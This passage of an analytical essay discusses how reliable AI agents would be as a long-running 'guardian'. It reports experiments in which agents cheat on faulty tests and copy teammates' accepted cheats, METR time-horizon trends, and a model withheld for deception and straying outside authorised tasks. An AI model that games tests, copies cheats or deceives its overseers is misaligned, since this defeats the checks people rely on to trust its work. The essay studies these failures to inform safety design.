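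When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. The cheating rate was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted.

With these figures, voting can fail badly. If five agents each have an independent 4% chance of cheating, a majority of them will cheat about 0.06% of the time. If all five have seen the accepted cheat and each has a 94% chance of copying it, a majority will cheat 99.8% of the time. In the second case, adding agents would make an honest majority less likely.

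In one experiment, catching cheats didn't stop other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record later cheated too. A guardian should therefore keep rejected designs away from the copies that propose new ones.

A shared instruction could also lead agents to cheat when they had no example to copy. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when they read a sentence saying that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when they did not. A single sentence that every copy reads can therefore cause a common-mode failure.

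Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds.

Some results were more encouraging. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, 39% cheated, slightly more than the 32% rate among agents with no earlier exposure. This suggests that a guardian could limit the spread of bad habits by restarting its copies often and using a different model as a check.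 It would have to choose that model carefully, since different models can share a weakness.

These experiments show that a failure rate measured on isolated agents can greatly underestimate the rate in a group. They don't show how often AI agents cheat in ordinary use, because all of them used programming tasks with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

### What a doubling time horizon means

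Successive releases provide evidence over a longer period about whether AI systems become more reliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, noticed that METR's results fit a simple pattern. An agent seems to have a constant chance of failing during each minute of a task, with minutes again measured by human working time. If h is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

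2^(−t/h).

The time horizon is then the agent's half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes, which implies a hazard of about 1.2% per minute and about a 24% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, that failing any one of them ruins the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

The formula also predicts that an agent can do tasks with 80% reliability only if they are about a third as long as its time horizon, and with 99% reliability only if they are about a seventieth as long. The measured figure for 80% was somewhat worse. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 15 minutes, about a quarter of its time horizon.

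The hazard halves each time the time horizon doubles. When Ord wrote, the time horizon was doubling about every seven months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarizes METR's figures as of October 2026, gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. It lists a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a likely 16 hours or more for some models. At 12 hours, the hazard is about 0.1% per minute. The chance of completing an eight-hour task has therefore risen from about 0.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Claude Opus 4.6.

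A geometric decline like this is fast enough for endless survival. If an AI did the same amount of work every day and its hazard kept halving every 129 days, its total hazard over an endless future would equal about 186 days of hazard at the present rate.

But the starting failure rate is far too high for a guardian. Even if the trend continued, an agent that began with a 12-hour time horizon and did one eight-hour task a day would fail at about 77 more tasks on average, and its chance of never failing again would be about one in 10³⁷. It would take about six and a half years for its failure rate on eight-hour tasks to fall to one in a million. As with airline flights, more work would also offset the gains. If the amount of work doubled every 129 days too, the number of failures per day would never fall.

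Later analysis casts doubt on the constant hazard. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) reports that Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that an agent's hazard probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that METR's curves can't settle this, because mixing easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall when it doesn't, as pooling aircraft did in Proschan's study. Zhao's analysis of repeated attempts at the same tasks suggests that the hazard may even rise during a task, but this depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

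The decline from one release to the next doesn't depend much on how this dispute is resolved. Zhao cites an analysis by Hamilton that fits a more flexible curve to recent models. On that curve, the hazard of a task of fixed length still falls geometrically, but by about 34% to 46% with each doubling of the time horizon instead of by half.

An agent's repeated attempts at a task also tend to fail together. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed. Independent attempts would have done so in about 60% of cases. A second attempt by the same model, or by a copy of it, would therefore help less than the model's average success rate suggests.

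METR's measurements are least informative about the low failure rates that matter most to a guardian. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the time horizon for 80% success was doubling about as fast as the one for 50%, but that METR had too few tasks to measure a horizon confidently at 95%. METR (2026) wrote in January that even its updated set of tasks included relatively few that the newest models couldn't do.

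Metavert reports that reviewers of tasks longer than eight hours judged at least 16% of the apparent successes to be illegitimate. If that share applied to a model with a measured success rate of 50%, its true success rate would be at most 42%.

### Misbehaviour from one release to the next

Ordinary task errors are becoming rarer, but misbehaviour is not declining steadily. In Vaid's experiments, when the shared record contained no accepted cheats, 9% of agents running GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, cheated, compared with 17% of those running GPT-5.6 Terra and 44% of those running GPT-5.6 Luna, two newer OpenAI models. Older models may cheat less partly because they are less able to cheat successfully. If so, that is a reason to expect some kinds of misbehaviour to increase with ability.

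Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In Vaid's own experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. That may be a real improvement between Claude versions, but the two studies used different tasks.

A new version can also be worse than its makers will accept. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

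OpenAI's gate worked as intended when it rejected a model that its developers considered unsafe. But the company had long experience of building such systems, so experience alone doesn't make each proposal safer than the last. A guardian whose proposals didn't become safer would need its gate to keep improving for its failure rate to keep falling.

Successive releases can show whether common failures are becoming rarer, because each version produces enough of them to count. The rate of rare, irreversible failures is much harder to establish from releases, because 20 could easily pass without a catastrophe even if each carried a 5% risk. Some irreversible failures would also leave nobody to record them, so people can only examine records from a world where those failures haven't happened.

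Past releases may also have been safe because the models had limited capabilities, which wouldn't be true of a guardian. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

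A guardian could not rely on limited capabilities to keep it safe, since it would have to be powerful enough to stop every serious threat to civilisation. If today's models are safe because they are weak, each gain in capability removes some of that protection, and better alignment has to replace it at least as quickly.

AI systems are also doing more of the work of building their successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the share keeps growing, people will depend more on each version of Claude to make the next one safe. A hidden flaw in the earlier version's aims could then affect both its successor's design and the tests meant to find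 the flaw.
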